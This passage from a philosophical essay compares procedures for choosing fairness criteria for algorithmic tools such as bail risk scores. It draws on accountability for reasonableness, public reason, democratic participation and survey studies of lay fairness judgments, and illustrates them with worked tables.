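The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin developed the procedure that Wong recommends, accountability for reasonableness, in the 1990s for rationing health care. Even the richest countries cannot pay for every treatment. Daniels argues that justice requires universal access to health care because health protects people's opportunities in life. But Badano (2017) explains in *If You’re a Rawlsian, How Come You’re So Close to Utilitarianism* that this principle is too general to settle particular conflicts, such as whether to give a few patients a large benefit or many patients a small one.

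Daniels and Sabin therefore ask when a patient has "sufficient reason to accept as fair" a decision to refuse them a treatment. They answer that the patient has sufficient reason if the decision came from a process that meets four conditions. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides which drugs the British health service must fund, endorses the approach. Wong thinks it suits the choice of fairness criteria because there, too, people make reasonable claims that cannot all be satisfied at once, and the decision-maker is often a private company.

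The court from the discussion of error rates, which detains anyone whose risk is at least 60 per cent, can serve as a test case. With 1,000 defendants in each group, these are the results of keeping that threshold and of the two ways to equalise the false positive rates:

| Policy | Harmless people jailed, group A | Harmless people jailed, group B | Released people who reoffend, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
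| Keep one threshold of 60 per cent | 100 | 60 | 420 |
| Lower group B's threshold to 50 per cent | 100 | 120 | 360 |
| Release half of group A's high-risk defendants by lot | 50 | 60 | 570 |

The publicity condition requires the court to publish its choice and its reasons. Wong adds that people must be able to read, in plain language, what the tool will do and which groups stand to gain or lose. A company that doesn't provide this is using the tool illegitimately. For a bail tool, the disclosure might look like the table above. Members of group B would learn from it that equal false positive rates could mean jailing 60 more harmless people from their group, which they could hardly guess from the criterion's name.

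Wong credits Northpointe with meeting the original condition when it defended its criterion after ProPublica's criticism. But by then Broward County had been scoring defendants for at least three years. A vendor may also be unable to say who gains and who loses, because it lacks data on race or cannot lawfully use it. The court would then have to produce the figures from its own records.

Under the relevance condition, the court must rely on reasons that would be accepted as relevant by "fair-minded" people, meaning those who want terms of cooperation they can justify to one another. Daniels suggests testing the reasons with a broad range of stakeholders. For bail, these would include prosecutors, public defenders, victims of crime and people who have been in jail. The court could not defend calibration merely by pointing out that the software already provides it. The resident who wants Black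 defendants jailed more readily would also have to offer a reason those defendants could recognise as relevant.

The revision and appeals condition requires a way to challenge the choice of criterion and to change it when new evidence or arguments appear. Appealing an individual score is not enough, since a score can be correct even when the court has chosen the wrong criterion. Barenstein's correction of ProPublica's data is the kind of evidence that should prompt a review. Wong considers this condition especially pressing for algorithms because the research is moving quickly and early mistakes are likely.

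The regulative condition calls for public enforcement of the other three. A vendor answers to its shareholders first and could abandon voluntary hearings if they became inconvenient. A state agency could forbid courts from using any bail tool whose vendor has not published the required figures.

Daniels bases the approach on what Rawls called pure procedural justice, where no independent standard exists for the right result and any outcome of a fair process is fair. This does not fit algorithms very well because, as Wielinga and Buijsman point out, AI systems usually have a standard of correct outcomes but cannot guarantee meeting it. If a court followed all four conditions and then ignored available evidence about group B, as the lender in the earlier example did, its decisions would still be unfair. The procedure is therefore better suited to choosing among criteria that are already defensible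 than to justifying whatever criterion is chosen.

### Reasons that everyone could accept

Critics of the relevance condition complain that Daniels and Sabin never define "fair-minded". Daniels and Sabin offer only an analogy with footballers, who accept the rules because the rules promote the game. The analogy may not hold for bail, because a prosecutor and a public defender may disagree about what bail is for, while footballers agree on what the game is.

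Badano uses NICE to show how little the condition excludes. NICE first assesses a treatment's cost-effectiveness, measured by the cost of each additional year of healthy life across the population. If the treatment does poorly, NICE may also consider how severe the disease is, whether the patients are children or near death, and whether they belong to a disadvantaged group. All these considerations are relevant, but the condition does not determine how to weigh them, so officials rely on intuition. Because they cannot fully explain their intuitions, powerful lobbies can influence the result without being noticed. Similarly, a court that always favoured the sheriff's preferred criterion could truthfully cite public safety each time.

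Badano also objects that the condition allows officials to give weight to total benefit, so they may deny a large benefit to a few patients to provide small benefits to many others. Following Rawls, Badano thinks it unfair to ask individuals to make such sacrifices for the sake of a group.

Badano suggests replacing relevance with full acceptability, which is close to what philosophers call public justification. Decision-makers would have to look for reasons that every reasonable person can accept. People count as reasonable if they want decisions that everyone with the same motive could accept. Rationing always produces losers, so Badano borrows a rule from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. Officials judge each option by how acceptable it is to the person with the strongest complaint against it, and choose the option that is most acceptable by this measure. To find it, they compare people two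 at a time and ask which has the stronger complaint.

Wong adopts this replacement and takes it to mean that officials must examine the claims of the people an algorithm harms, especially the most vulnerable, and may not override those claims for the sake of overall efficiency.

In the bail case, releasing half of group A's high-risk defendants by lot spares 50 harmless people from jail but also frees 150 people who will reoffend. An official who compares individuals starts with each person's complaint rather than these totals. If detention lasts for weeks and the crimes are petty thefts, a harmless person in jail has a stronger complaint than a victim of theft, which favours the lottery. But the same comparison favours releasing everyone over all three policies, because each of them jails some harmless people. If one of the crimes is a murder, the victim has the strongest complaint, and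 the comparison seems to favour detaining everyone.

Some contractualists avoid such extremes by letting the number of claims count when the weaker claims are strong enough to be relevant. Badano mentions this possibility and presents full acceptability as a direction for research, not a finished theory. If numbers counted in this way, the court would have to decide whether a theft is serious enough to count against a month in jail, which is another judgement of the kind Badano hoped not to leave to intuition.

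Full acceptability also fits the fairness criteria poorly, because it compares individuals while they compare groups. A harmless person whom the court jails has the same complaint in either group, unless detention does more damage to members of one group, as Zhang argues it does to Black defendants. Full acceptability therefore gives more guidance on how readily a court should detain people than on whether two groups' false positive rates should match.

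Wong worries that both versions of the condition favour people who are good at formal argument. The remedy may be to include storytelling and rhetoric in public deliberation, as the political philosopher Iris Marion Young wanted. A former detainee who describes losing a job after a week in jail gives the court a relevant reason, even without mentioning a fairness criterion.

### Who is affected by a bail tool?

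Under the all-affected principle, both defendants and possible victims of crime should have a say. Lowering group B's threshold would jail 60 more people who would not have reoffended and 60 more who would have. Nobody knows in advance who the victims will be, so every resident can claim to be affected. If a county with 2,000 defendants and 500,000 other residents gave each person an equal vote, the defendants would have almost no influence, though they have the most to lose. Weighting votes by what each person has at stake would help them, but someone would then have to compare a month in jail with a higher risk of burglary, which is much of what the dispute is about.

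The options under discussion also determine who is affected. Defendants in group B with a 50 per cent risk have little at stake until someone proposes lowering their threshold. The officials who draw up the options therefore partly decide who is entitled to discuss them.

Some political theorists would include only people whom the decision can coerce. This rule gives defendants a claim that future victims lack, since a court does not coerce victims. But the police could arrest almost any resident, so the rule might again include almost everybody. It would at least include non-citizens who cannot vote, whose place in the process Wong leaves undecided.

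The all-affected principle is more convincing as a way to notice who has been left out than as a rule for distributing votes. A county that consults the police and victims' groups but nobody who has been in jail has plainly omitted people with a great deal at stake.

### Legislators, regulators and panels

Narayanan thinks democratic politics, including public debate as well as elections, is the proper place to decide how much inequality between groups is tolerable. He expects the public to fiercely resist a criterion they find unpalatable, however well a philosopher defends it. This is a point about whether people will accept a criterion, rather than whether it is justified. Criteria that help disadvantaged groups may struggle to win acceptance, since redistribution, Narayanan adds, is broadly unpopular in the United States.

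The argument about authority is stronger. When a public agency does not specify its goals, the engineers who build its model end up choosing them without the authority to do so. Narayanan gives the example of organ transplants, where allocation algorithms have prioritised utilitarian aims, such as maximising the years of life saved, over other moral considerations, apparently without much public awareness or debate.

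This does not mean that everyone should take part directly. In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes the demand that more people be more involved in more decisions about AI. Himmelreich argues that this demand rests on weak grounds, duplicates existing institutions, uses resources in ways that cause injustice, creates moral oversights of its own and is the wrong kind of response to the injustices that motivate it. Himmelreich would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

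In *Beyond Participatory AI*, Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) reply to the objection that the case for participation in AI has weak grounds. As they explain the objection, participation takes time and money and may lead to worse-informed decisions, so it needs a justification, such as the presence of coercion. Himmelreich denies that AI creates new coercion and finds it coercive only in sectors that already were, such as the courts. Maas and Moreno Inglés answer that people can no longer opt out of AI in medicine, finance and law, and that this is coercion in a broader sense. That stretches the word, but the argument for participation in decisions about bail tools does not depend on the broader sense, because jail is coercive on any definition.

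For bail, the objection about duplication matters more, because legislatures already make bail law and higher courts already hear appeals. But an institution can have authority over a criterion without using it, and a court that never discusses the criterion will probably get calibration by default. A legislature could correct this by requiring an agency to choose a criterion openly and to meet the four conditions. This would fit Himmelreich's positive proposal and satisfy most of the requirements of Wong's framework. *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) is more optimistic about democratising AI and argues that eight common objections to it are misconceptions, though it allows that there may be drawbacks.

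Wielinga and Buijsman think developers must listen to the people whose lives a system shapes in order to treat them as equals. This reason for participation applies even if experts would get better results alone, whereas officials who consulted people only to improve a tool could then stop. It supports giving people a real say, but not necessarily a direct one. Maas and Moreno Inglés, who defend participation, want representative groups to take part instead of everyone.

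Elected politicians do not always uphold a careful procedure. In 2005, British newspapers and patients' groups campaigned for the health service to fund the drug Herceptin for early-stage breast cancer before the European regulator had licensed it for that use or NICE had assessed it. Badano recounts that the health secretary met staff from a local health authority that had insisted on waiting for the licence, and that the authority then reversed its decision. If a released defendant committed murder, a court could face similar pressure to abandon its criterion. A regulator independent of ministers may resist such pressure better, but defendants may also find it harder to influence.

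The remaining option is a panel of affected people. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) warns of "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses people's involvement to make its plans look legitimate. For example, some cities require workshops before they approve building projects, but these can become performances in which the experts ignore what people tell them.

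A consultation may also mean little outside the place where it was held, as when a vendor consults defendants in one county and then sells the tool in fifty others. The table above would look different in a county where the two groups had similar risks. Sloane and colleagues recommend designing each consultation for its own context. They also recommend asking people whose labour improves a system for their consent and offering to pay them. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, see the same danger of co-optation but think participation can also empower people.

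These criticisms apply to consultation without power, and they can also apply to Wong's framework. Maas and Moreno Inglés use Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder" of citizen participation. On its lowest rungs, officials manipulate citizens or educate them into agreement. In the middle, officials listen but need not act on what they hear, and at the top, citizens share or control the decision. A court on the middle rungs could satisfy a lenient reading of the four conditions by publishing and answering every objection while keeping its existing criterion. Maas and Moreno Inglés argue that stakeholders need the power to refuse a system altogether. A panel that could veto the purchase of a bail tool would have that power, though its members would still owe the residents they did not consult reasons for their decision.

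### When to ask

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked people online to vote on which facts an algorithm may fairly use, then designed the algorithm to follow the results. Wong objects that voters in such a poll never exchange reasons, so they learn nothing from the people the algorithm harms.

Polls and debates share a more basic difficulty. In a 1959 paper on how administrators make policy, the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that people cannot usefully rank their values before they see particular policies. Someone may put freedom ahead of security in one decision and reverse the order in another, where freedom would require giving up much more. Administrators therefore choose directly between policies, and they can agree on one without agreeing on what it is for. Narayanan thinks this is a serious problem for algorithms, because engineers normally need to know the goals before they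 can build anything.

In the bail example, if a pollster asked residents whether harmless defendants should run the same risk of jail in both groups, many would probably say yes. Some of them would change their minds on learning that one way to achieve this jails 60 more harmless people and the other frees 150 more people who will reoffend. A survey taken before anyone has built a model may therefore reveal little about which policy people would support.

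Waiting for a finished model has the opposite disadvantage, because the main choices may already be fixed. Geurts, Vanacken and colleagues (2026) observe that organisations often involve stakeholders only after fixing the key boundaries of a system. Once a court has signed a contract for a risk tool, residents can still compare thresholds, but it may be too late to suggest electronic monitoring instead.

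Narayanan proposes discussing values while building and evaluating models, so that people can see what each trade-off means in practice. A court could begin by asking a panel of residents whether it should predict reoffending at all and what else it might do with the money. If they supported a tool, the vendor could build several versions, test them on local records and publish the results in plain language. The panel could reject them all. The court would consult residents again once it had a year of real outcomes. This would be slow and expensive, and the vendor would still control which options the panel saw.

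Lindblom's account also conflicts with the demand for public reasons. If officials can agree on a policy without agreeing on why, they may have no shared rationale to publish, and Badano would suspect that a lobby had influenced them. But others can still infer some of the officials' priorities from what they chose. Suppose the court keeps its single threshold and places no value on equal rates for their own sake. It has declined to lower group B's threshold, which would detain 60 more future reoffenders but also jail 60 more harmless people, so it must regard a needless detention as at least as bad as a missed reoffender. It has also declined to release defendants by lot, which would spare 50 harmless people but free 150 more reoffenders, so it must regard a needless detention as at most three times as bad. The court could publish that range, and defence lawyers could check whether its later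 decisions stayed within it.

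## Must a criterion be justifiable to people who reject egalitarianism?

Suppose the court publishes reasons that rest on the idea that inequality between groups is unjust in itself. Some residents will reject that idea. Libertarians, for instance, think a distribution is unjust only if force, theft or deception produced it. If the court adopts an egalitarian criterion anyway, these residents will have to live under a rule whose basis they reject.

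Rawls developed the idea of public reason for conflicts of this kind. As Kugelberg (2021) explains in *Civic equality as a democratic basis for public reason*, the idea starts from the fact that people who reason freely about religion and morality reach different conclusions, sometimes without anyone making a mistake. Only a state that used force could make them agree. Officials should therefore justify laws by values that all reasonable citizens share, such as freedom, equality and fairness, rather than by the truth of one religion or philosophy of life. Citizens may still disagree about what these values require. Rawls thought they should then vote, and that the result binds the minority.

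### Holding a lender to public reason

*Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (Binns, 2017) applies the idea of public reason to automated decisions. A bank is accountable to an applicant if it owes the applicant a justification and may face a sanction when the applicant finds that justification inadequate. But the two may judge the justification by different standards, as when the bank cites the past success of machine learning methods that the applicant distrusts. If the bank's standards prevail, accountability becomes a formality, but if the applicant's do, anyone with unusual views can block a careful system. Binns proposes requiring the bank to defend its system in terms that all reasonable people could accept.

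These terms include standards of evidence. A car insurer may find that women drive more responsibly, although being a woman does not cause responsible driving. Some people think only a cause can justify charging different premiums, so the insurer may have to show more than a correlation. The requirement also limits which complaints are valid. Suppose landlords used to favour tenants of one religion, and a rental agency removes this bias from its data before building a scoring system. A tenant who loses the old advantage has no valid complaint, because not everyone could accept religion as a reason for better treatment.

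Binns's proposal is more useful for ruling out bad reasons than for choosing a criterion. Binns lists equality of opportunity among the principles that citizens might share, but Arif Khan and colleagues matched different criteria with different versions of that principle. A lender that calibrates its scores and one that equalises its approval rates could therefore both appeal to equality of opportunity.

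In *Why Moral Agreement is Not Enough to Address Algorithmic Structural Bias*, Benton (2022) objects that the values a society shares may be discriminatory. Liberal societies expect believers to accept freedom of conscience, so a religious fundamentalist cannot defend their doctrine in public reason. Benton worries that a content filter built on liberal values might remove a post declaring that there is only one God, although its writer was only stating a belief. Because people seldom notice the values they take for granted, Benton wants each generation to audit them.

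Agreement does not make a rule fair. In a town where nearly everyone thinks women are unsuited to management, most people might agree on a hiring rule that excludes women. But Rawls asked what people could accept as free and equal citizens, and the women in this town could not accept that rule. Benton's point applies better to norms that sound neutral. "Hire on merit" may disadvantage women if employers treat an unbroken career as a sign of merit, and an audit could expose this. But the auditors would need their own standard, and Benton does not say how they should proceed. If they look for violations of equality, they rely on one of the liberal values they are meant to examine.

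### The case against egalitarian accounts of bias

*Public justification and normatively meaningful bias* (2025), a paper in *Bioethics*, draws a much stronger conclusion from the demand for public reasons. In its opening case, a bank's algorithm lends less often to members of an ethnic minority, which adds to racial inequality in wealth. The gap disappears once one controls for income, assets, education and credit history. Minority applicants do worse on these measures because they have suffered discrimination at school, in housing and at work, and they really are less likely to repay. Whether the algorithm is biased seems to depend on what kind of connection to injustice bias requires.

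The paper argues that public bodies and campaigners should not settle this by imposing an egalitarian answer. Its argument has four premises:

1. To call an algorithm biased in a public setting is to make a moral demand, for example that its owner improve it, restrict its use or compensate people.
2. When people use power or pressure to make others comply with a moral demand, the demand is permissible only if nobody could reasonably disagree with it.
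3. The dominant accounts of bias assume that justice is egalitarian and that any action that contributes to injustice is wrong.
4. People can reasonably disagree with both assumptions.

It follows that imposing these accounts through laws, official guidelines or activism is wrong. In the paper, a disagreement is reasonable only if both sides have equally good evidence and adequate moral motivation, and still disagree when both reason flawlessly.

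The paper then offers a replacement definition. An algorithm is biased against a group if and only if

- it is less accurate for that group than for others;
- its use violates distributive justice even on the most permissive reasonable theory; and
- nobody could reasonably deny that the violation involves the algorithm's users shirking their responsibilities.

If the bank predicts repayment equally accurately for everyone, the first condition is not met, so the algorithm is not biased, however much it widens the gap in wealth.

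A medical example shows how the second condition works. Diabetic retinopathy is an eye disease that can require referral to a specialist. The table shows how many of every 100 patients who need a referral would get one under different policies, where M is an ethnic group:

| Policy | Members of M | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Human graders | 90 | 90 |
| Good algorithm for all | 97 | 100 |
| Weaker algorithm for all | 89 | 100 |
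| Weaker algorithm for non-members, human graders for M | 90 | 100 |

The good algorithm helps both groups, but it violates equal opportunity, which the human graders satisfied. A strict egalitarian would forbid it, and a moderate one would see at least something wrong with it. Someone who thinks justice requires only a decent minimum would see nothing wrong with it, so by the paper's definition the algorithm is not biased.

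The weaker algorithm is different because it puts members of M below the accepted standard of care, which is 90. Egalitarians and believers in a decent minimum object to this, and so do utilitarians, since the policy in the last row is better for M and no worse for anyone else. Even libertarians can object that doctors deceive patients who expect normal care. Calling this algorithm biased is therefore publicly justifiable.

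### Who has to justify what?

The first premise is plausible. When ProPublica called COMPAS biased, it was making a demand as well as comparing two rates. An auditor who wants to avoid making a demand can report the false positive rates without calling the tool biased. But the premise also applies to a vendor that calls its tool unbiased to persuade a court that defendants have no grounds for complaint, so that claim would need public justification too.

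The second premise is more problematic. *Public justification and normatively meaningful bias* accepts that, in public disputes, "the least demanding of the reasonable moral theories wins out". It defends this by arguing that people who impose a contestable demand are pushing others around instead of treating them as moral equals. It also denies that the requirement would rule out most laws. Libertarians have defended compulsory vaccination, for example, because unvaccinated people endanger others.

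According to the paper, libertarians need not approve of every existing distribution either. They can object to wealth that a family owes to slavery, and to inequality in how a state hands out tax money. The paper describes a libertarianism that permits direct racial discrimination as unreasonable. But libertarians who only oppose laws against such discrimination can still call it wrong and use social pressure to stop it.

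These replies soften the requirement, but in the bank's case it still favours the existing distribution. People who want to change the lending rule must convince every reasonable person, while the bank need not convince the applicants it refuses. One might answer that a bank makes no moral demand on people by refusing them a loan, which is a fair reply if they can easily borrow elsewhere.

A court cannot give this reply, because it uses force whether or not it corrects a disparity. In the bail example, keeping a single threshold of 60 per cent means jailing 100 harmless people from group A and 60 from group B. Each of them can ask for a justification. A libertarian might object first to jailing people for crimes they have not committed. The least demanding policy might therefore be to detain fewer people rather than leave the tool unchanged.

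One can also apply the requirement to itself. Under it, regulators and activists must stop using egalitarian accounts of bias, yet Kugelberg names several democratic theorists who deny that political power must be justified by public reasons. If their disagreement is reasonable, the requirement forbids anyone to impose it on them. Its defenders would have to show that these theorists are mistaken.

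### Are the accounts of bias really egalitarian?

To support the third premise, the paper quotes definitions of bias that refer to compounding inequities, unfair outcomes and harm to protected classes. It then claims that all existing accounts treat contributing to structural inequality as enough for bias. This claim is too broad, since Northpointe defended COMPAS by comparing reoffending rates among people with similar scores, and Hedden's and Hinsch's accounts of fairness do not depend on structural inequality either. Even when a criterion has an egalitarian defence, it may have others. Hellman's concern that courts should weigh mistakes the same way for every race could appeal to someone who doesn't mind unequal wealth.

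The fourth premise has two parts. The paper cites the levelling-down objection against egalitarianism and notes that utilitarians regard everyone's well-being as equally important without requiring that it be equal. It concedes that neither point is decisive. The two points show that people disagree, but the paper's own definition requires a disagreement that would survive flawless reasoning, which is much harder to establish.

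The case against blaming everyone who causally contributes to an injustice is stronger. Taylor Swift has probably benefited from prejudice against musicians who are not white, thin or heterosexual, so each ticket she sells may widen an unjust inequality. Hardly anyone would think she acts wrongly by selling them. Similarly, legislators who enforce racial segregation do wrong, but a family that later sells its house at the market price may not.

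The paper adds a more realistic version of the eye disease case. Members of M make up at least 20 per cent of diabetics but only 7.3 per cent of referrals, mainly because many have insecure jobs and cannot afford time off for screening. Using the good algorithm would lower M's share of referrals to 7.1 per cent, because it helps other patients slightly more. One can reasonably think that governments and employers should deal with insecure work, and that the clinic does nothing wrong by using the algorithm. A public body has a weaker excuse when it helped to cause the disadvantage, so a court whose data reflect biased policing by the same state is more like the legislators than the family selling its house.

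### Does the new definition avoid the choice?

The replacement definition applies only if an algorithm is "less accurate" for one group, but there are several ways to measure accuracy. COMPAS was right almost equally often about Black and white defendants, although its false positive and false negative rates differed widely between the two groups. Someone must choose a measure before applying the definition, which again means choosing among fairness criteria.

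Because of the accuracy condition, the new definition also leaves out a case that is wrong by the paper's own account. American officials once used literacy tests to stop Black citizens from voting. Such a test could serve this purpose while measuring literacy equally well for both races, so it would not be biased under the new definition.

Calibration also fails the paper's test as a general requirement. Lippert-Rasmussen denies that a lack of calibration entails unfair bias, and Hu doubts that calibration gives scores the same meaning for everyone. Their disagreement with calibration's defenders looks at least as reasonable as the disagreement between libertarians and egalitarians. A narrower demand does pass the test. If a court knows its scores overstate women's risk and jails them anyway, even a libertarian can object that it is using force on the basis of an error.

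Statistical parity fails the test more clearly, because its usual defences depend on contested views about the causes of inequality and who should remedy them. Equal error rates fail as a general rule too, as the good eye algorithm shows. That leaves a minimum standard of performance for every group and a ban on treating people differently because of race when they pose the same risk.

Whether an algorithm is acceptable can then depend on who sets the minimum. Suppose doctors have long neglected group M and detect only 70 per cent of its cases. An algorithm that detects 75 per cent would meet a minimum based on M's current care, but not one based on the 90 per cent detection rate for other patients.

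### What could the people subject to a system endorse?

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *What Can Agents Reasonably Endorse?*, start with the people a system judges rather than those who would have to change it. Under their Reasonable Endorsement Test, an action is wrong unless it follows principles that all the people subjected to it could reasonably endorse. The test is based on respect for autonomy, which they understand as people's capacity to decide what matters to them and act on it. People can endorse a principle because it fits their own values or because it is a fair term of cooperation.

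Rubel and colleagues' main example is IMPACT, a system for evaluating teachers in Washington, D.C. The city fired teachers with scores in roughly the bottom 2 per cent in 2010 and the bottom 5 per cent in 2011. The scores relied heavily on pupils' test results, although the American Statistical Association reported that teachers account for only about 1 to 14 per cent of the variation in such results. Rubel and colleagues argue that teachers could not reasonably endorse the system because it was unreliable, held them responsible for the effects of their pupils' poverty, put their careers at stake, and probably placed a heavier burden on teachers from minority groups.

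This test leads to a different conclusion about the bank case than the *Bioethics* paper does. The predictions may be reliable, but minority applicants are not responsible for the discrimination that made them riskier, and a refusal adds to the harm it has already done them. Because a home loan is so important, these applicants probably could not endorse the rule.

To test calibration, Rubel and colleagues imagine a simplified COMPAS:

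| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, would reoffend | 160 | 40 |
| High risk, would not reoffend | 40 | 10 |
| Low risk, would reoffend | 20 | 20 |
| Low risk, would not reoffend | 80 | 80 |

In each race, 80 per cent of the people labelled high risk would reoffend, as would 20 per cent of those labelled low risk. Rubel and colleagues say that Black defendants are twice as likely to be wrongly labelled high risk, but they divide the number wrongly labelled by all defendants of each race (40/300 and 10/150). ProPublica's comparison used only people who did not reoffend. On that measure, the false positive rates here are 40/120 (33 per cent) and 10/90 (11 per cent), a ratio of three to one.

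In this example, people of both races use drugs at similar rates, but the police search Black people more often. Rubel and colleagues compare the tool with a second one, used where the police do not discriminate, that makes mistakes about everyone as often as the first does about Black defendants. The second tool is worse for white defendants and no better for Black defendants, yet Rubel and colleagues find only the first objectionable. They conclude that an uneven burden can make even a reliable system impossible to endorse.

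But the two places differ in how the police behave as well as in their error rates, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters. If the police were impartial in both places, preferring the second tool would look much more like levelling down.

Calibration is therefore not enough to pass this test, and neither are equal false positive rates. Lowering group B's threshold in the bail example would equalise the rates by jailing another 60 harmless people, who could also refuse to endorse the policy. The court would have to compare these people's burdens with those of others, much as Badano's full acceptability requires.

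The test gives clearer guidance about how to use a score. Northpointe built COMPAS to help with decisions such as supervision and drug treatment, and warned against using it for sentencing. A defendant might accept an imperfect score that leads to treatment but reject the same score as a reason for a longer sentence.

### Reasons that opponents can weigh

Kugelberg defends public reason without giving libertarians a veto. The argument starts from civic equality, which is citizens' equal standing before the state. Two governments might pass the same redistributive tax, one justifying it by the Christian God's preference for the poor and the other by fairness. A Muslim who wants to contest the first justification on its own terms has to argue about a theology she does not believe, while someone who opposes the second can reply with his own view of fairness. Kugelberg thinks only the second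 government treats its opponents as civic equals.

The state must therefore give reasons that each citizen can assess by some standard they hold, whether or not others share it. Kugelberg calls this convergence accessibility. It idealises real citizens slightly, by assuming that they make no faulty inferences, have easily available information and regard others as moral equals. These citizens must be able to recognise that the reasons for a law are relevant, even if they disagree with the law.

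Statistical parity, equal error rates and calibration can all pass this test. A legislature might require equal false positive rates because harmless people of every race should run the same risk of jail. A libertarian can weigh that reason because she also cares about innocent people's liberty, and she can argue that setting different thresholds for different races would be worse. If she loses the vote, the state has not treated her as a lesser citizen. But if a county says only that its vendor's confidential analysis favoured calibration, it has not given her a reason she can assess.

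This standard is more workable for courts than the one in the *Bioethics* paper. Any bail policy places serious burdens on someone, so a court may have no option that every reasonable person would accept. People who reject egalitarianism should be able to challenge a criterion, but their agreement isn't required.

Kugelberg's test concerns the kind of reason a state may give, so it leaves the choice among the criteria to argument and voting. An accessible reason can support a bad policy, and Kugelberg allows that a serious enough injustice may itself violate civic equality. The 60 harmless people whom the court would jail by lowering group B's threshold might have this complaint even if they understood the court's reasons.

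## What do people choose when they are asked?

Kugelberg leaves the choice among fairness criteria to argument and voting, so it matters how people would vote. Researchers have described lenders, employers and courts to members of the public and asked which ways of treating groups are fair. The answers differ widely. Most participants in a 2019 experiment judged algorithms in a way that roughly matched statistical parity, but nobody in a 2026 study chose that criterion.

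### Trading fairness for accuracy

In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) assigned each of 777 Americans to a case about health insurance, hiring, prison sentences or mortgages. Some participants had to choose among four systems that traded fairness against accuracy. The first strongly favoured brunettes but was otherwise correct, the last favoured nobody but was highly inaccurate, and the other two fell in between.

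Preferences depended strongly on context. Participants also tended to see unfair results as inaccurate, which makes their choices hard to interpret. To someone who thinks this way, a system that favours brunettes is already inaccurate for everyone else, so rejecting it may not feel like giving up accuracy. Hair colour is also a weak substitute for race, because courts and employers have no long history of discriminating by hair colour. In three of the four cases, participants preferred human decision-makers to automated ones, so some might have rejected all four systems if they could.

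### A different criterion for each feature

Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, gave people much more freedom. They recruited 30 people with no training in AI and showed each a model that rated applicants' credit as good or bad. In sessions of nearly two hours, participants picked the features, such as age or gender, on which they wanted the model to be fair. For each feature, they chose one of eight criteria or made up their own, then said how much unfairness they would tolerate.

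The analysis covers 26 of these people, who produced 128 pairs of a feature and a criterion:

| Criterion | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | 31 |
| A criterion of the participant's own | 28 |
| Equal opportunity | 20 |
| Conditional statistical parity | 18 |
| Consistency | 18 |
| Equalised odds | 10 |
| Equal false positive rates, or predictive parity | 3 |
| Statistical parity | 0 |

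In the study, counterfactual fairness means that an applicant's rating stays the same if only the applicant's gender, for example, changes on the form. Consistency means that similar applicants get similar ratings.

A model that does not use gender automatically passes this test of counterfactual fairness. It could still reject far more women than men, for instance by relying on job histories that differ between the sexes. The most popular criterion is therefore close to a rule that the model ignore the feature. Three of the 26 participants asked for exactly that rule for some features, but Luo and colleagues left those answers out because they concerned the model's inputs rather than its results. They also left out four people who wanted the bank to use only facts about ability to repay. Support for ignoring group membership may therefore be greater than the table shows.

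Twenty participants used different criteria for different features. For foreign workers, the most common choice was equalised odds. For gender, seven people made up their own criterion, usually by combining existing ones. Many wanted to protect applicants in ways that discrimination law does not, and 15 wanted the model to be fair between applicants with and without a registered telephone. Participants also changed their minds as they worked, and ten revised their priorities at the end.

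Participants set strict limits. Those who chose equalised odds for foreign workers would tolerate an average deviation of 3.2 per cent, whereas experts commonly allow 10 or 20 per cent. But participants were not asked what they would give up to stay within these limits, so it is unclear how many would insist on them if the bank had to make many more mistakes.

### Differences that people accept

People may want equal treatment less when they think the groups really differ. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, tested this in an experiment on infra-marginality, the problem that error rates can differ between groups even under a single threshold. Participants read about a hospital that uses AI to detect cancer in two races. In most questions they learned how accurate a model was when trained and tested on one race alone, and in many they also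 learned how much training data each race had. They then rated the fairness of three systems trained on both races. In one question, the separate models were 88 per cent accurate for race A and 78 per cent for race B:

| System | Accuracy for race A | Accuracy for race B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal at the higher level | 88% | 88% |
| Equal at the average | 83% | 83% |
| Unequal, like the separate models | 88% | 78% |

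When the separate models were equally accurate, participants thought equal systems were fairer. When the separate models differed by ten points, the unequal system received the highest average ratings. This is surprising because the first system is better for race B than the unequal one and no worse for race A. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants treated the separate models as a reference point and judged changes from it. Since most participants had some technical knowledge, they may also have doubted that a hospital could build the first system.

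Participants' ratings also depended on the apparent cause of the gap. When one race had the more accurate model despite having a third as much data as the other, presumably because cancer was easier to detect in that race, participants tended to clearly favour the unequal system. When the race with the more accurate model also had more data, which could explain its advantage, the ratings of the three systems did not differ significantly.

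The experiment is only indirect evidence about infra-marginality, because it varied the models' accuracy, not how risk is spread within each group. The sample is also narrow. Of the 380 people who started the survey, only 85 finished it and passed the checks for careful answers.

### Favouring disadvantaged groups

*Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) examines attitudes to a policy much like Zhang's more lenient treatment of Black defendants. It reports one experiment on hiring with 598 Americans and another on bail with 595. Some participants read about an algorithm that favoured members of historically disadvantaged groups over others with similar records. Others read about one that favoured privileged groups, or one that treated similar people alike whatever their group. The rest learned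 nothing about how the algorithm treated groups.

In both experiments, participants gave the best ratings to the algorithm that treated similar people alike, regardless of their own politics or race. In hiring, they preferred an algorithm that favoured disadvantaged groups to one that favoured privileged groups, but in bail decisions they rated the two equally badly.

These averages hide disagreements. The more liberal participants were, the more they supported the hiring algorithm that favoured disadvantaged groups. In the bail experiment, non-white participants thought such an algorithm fairer than white participants did. White participants in that experiment were also less likely to name racial minorities as disadvantaged, which Lima and colleagues think explains part of the disagreement. Telling participants about past and present discrimination made no significant difference to their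 ratings.

The idea of treating similar people alike has wide support, but it is compatible with more than one fairness criterion. A court that applies one threshold to calibrated scores could claim to do this, because it treats people with the same score alike. A court that equalises error rates could also claim to do it, if "similar" means that two people would behave the same way after release.

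### What earlier experiments found

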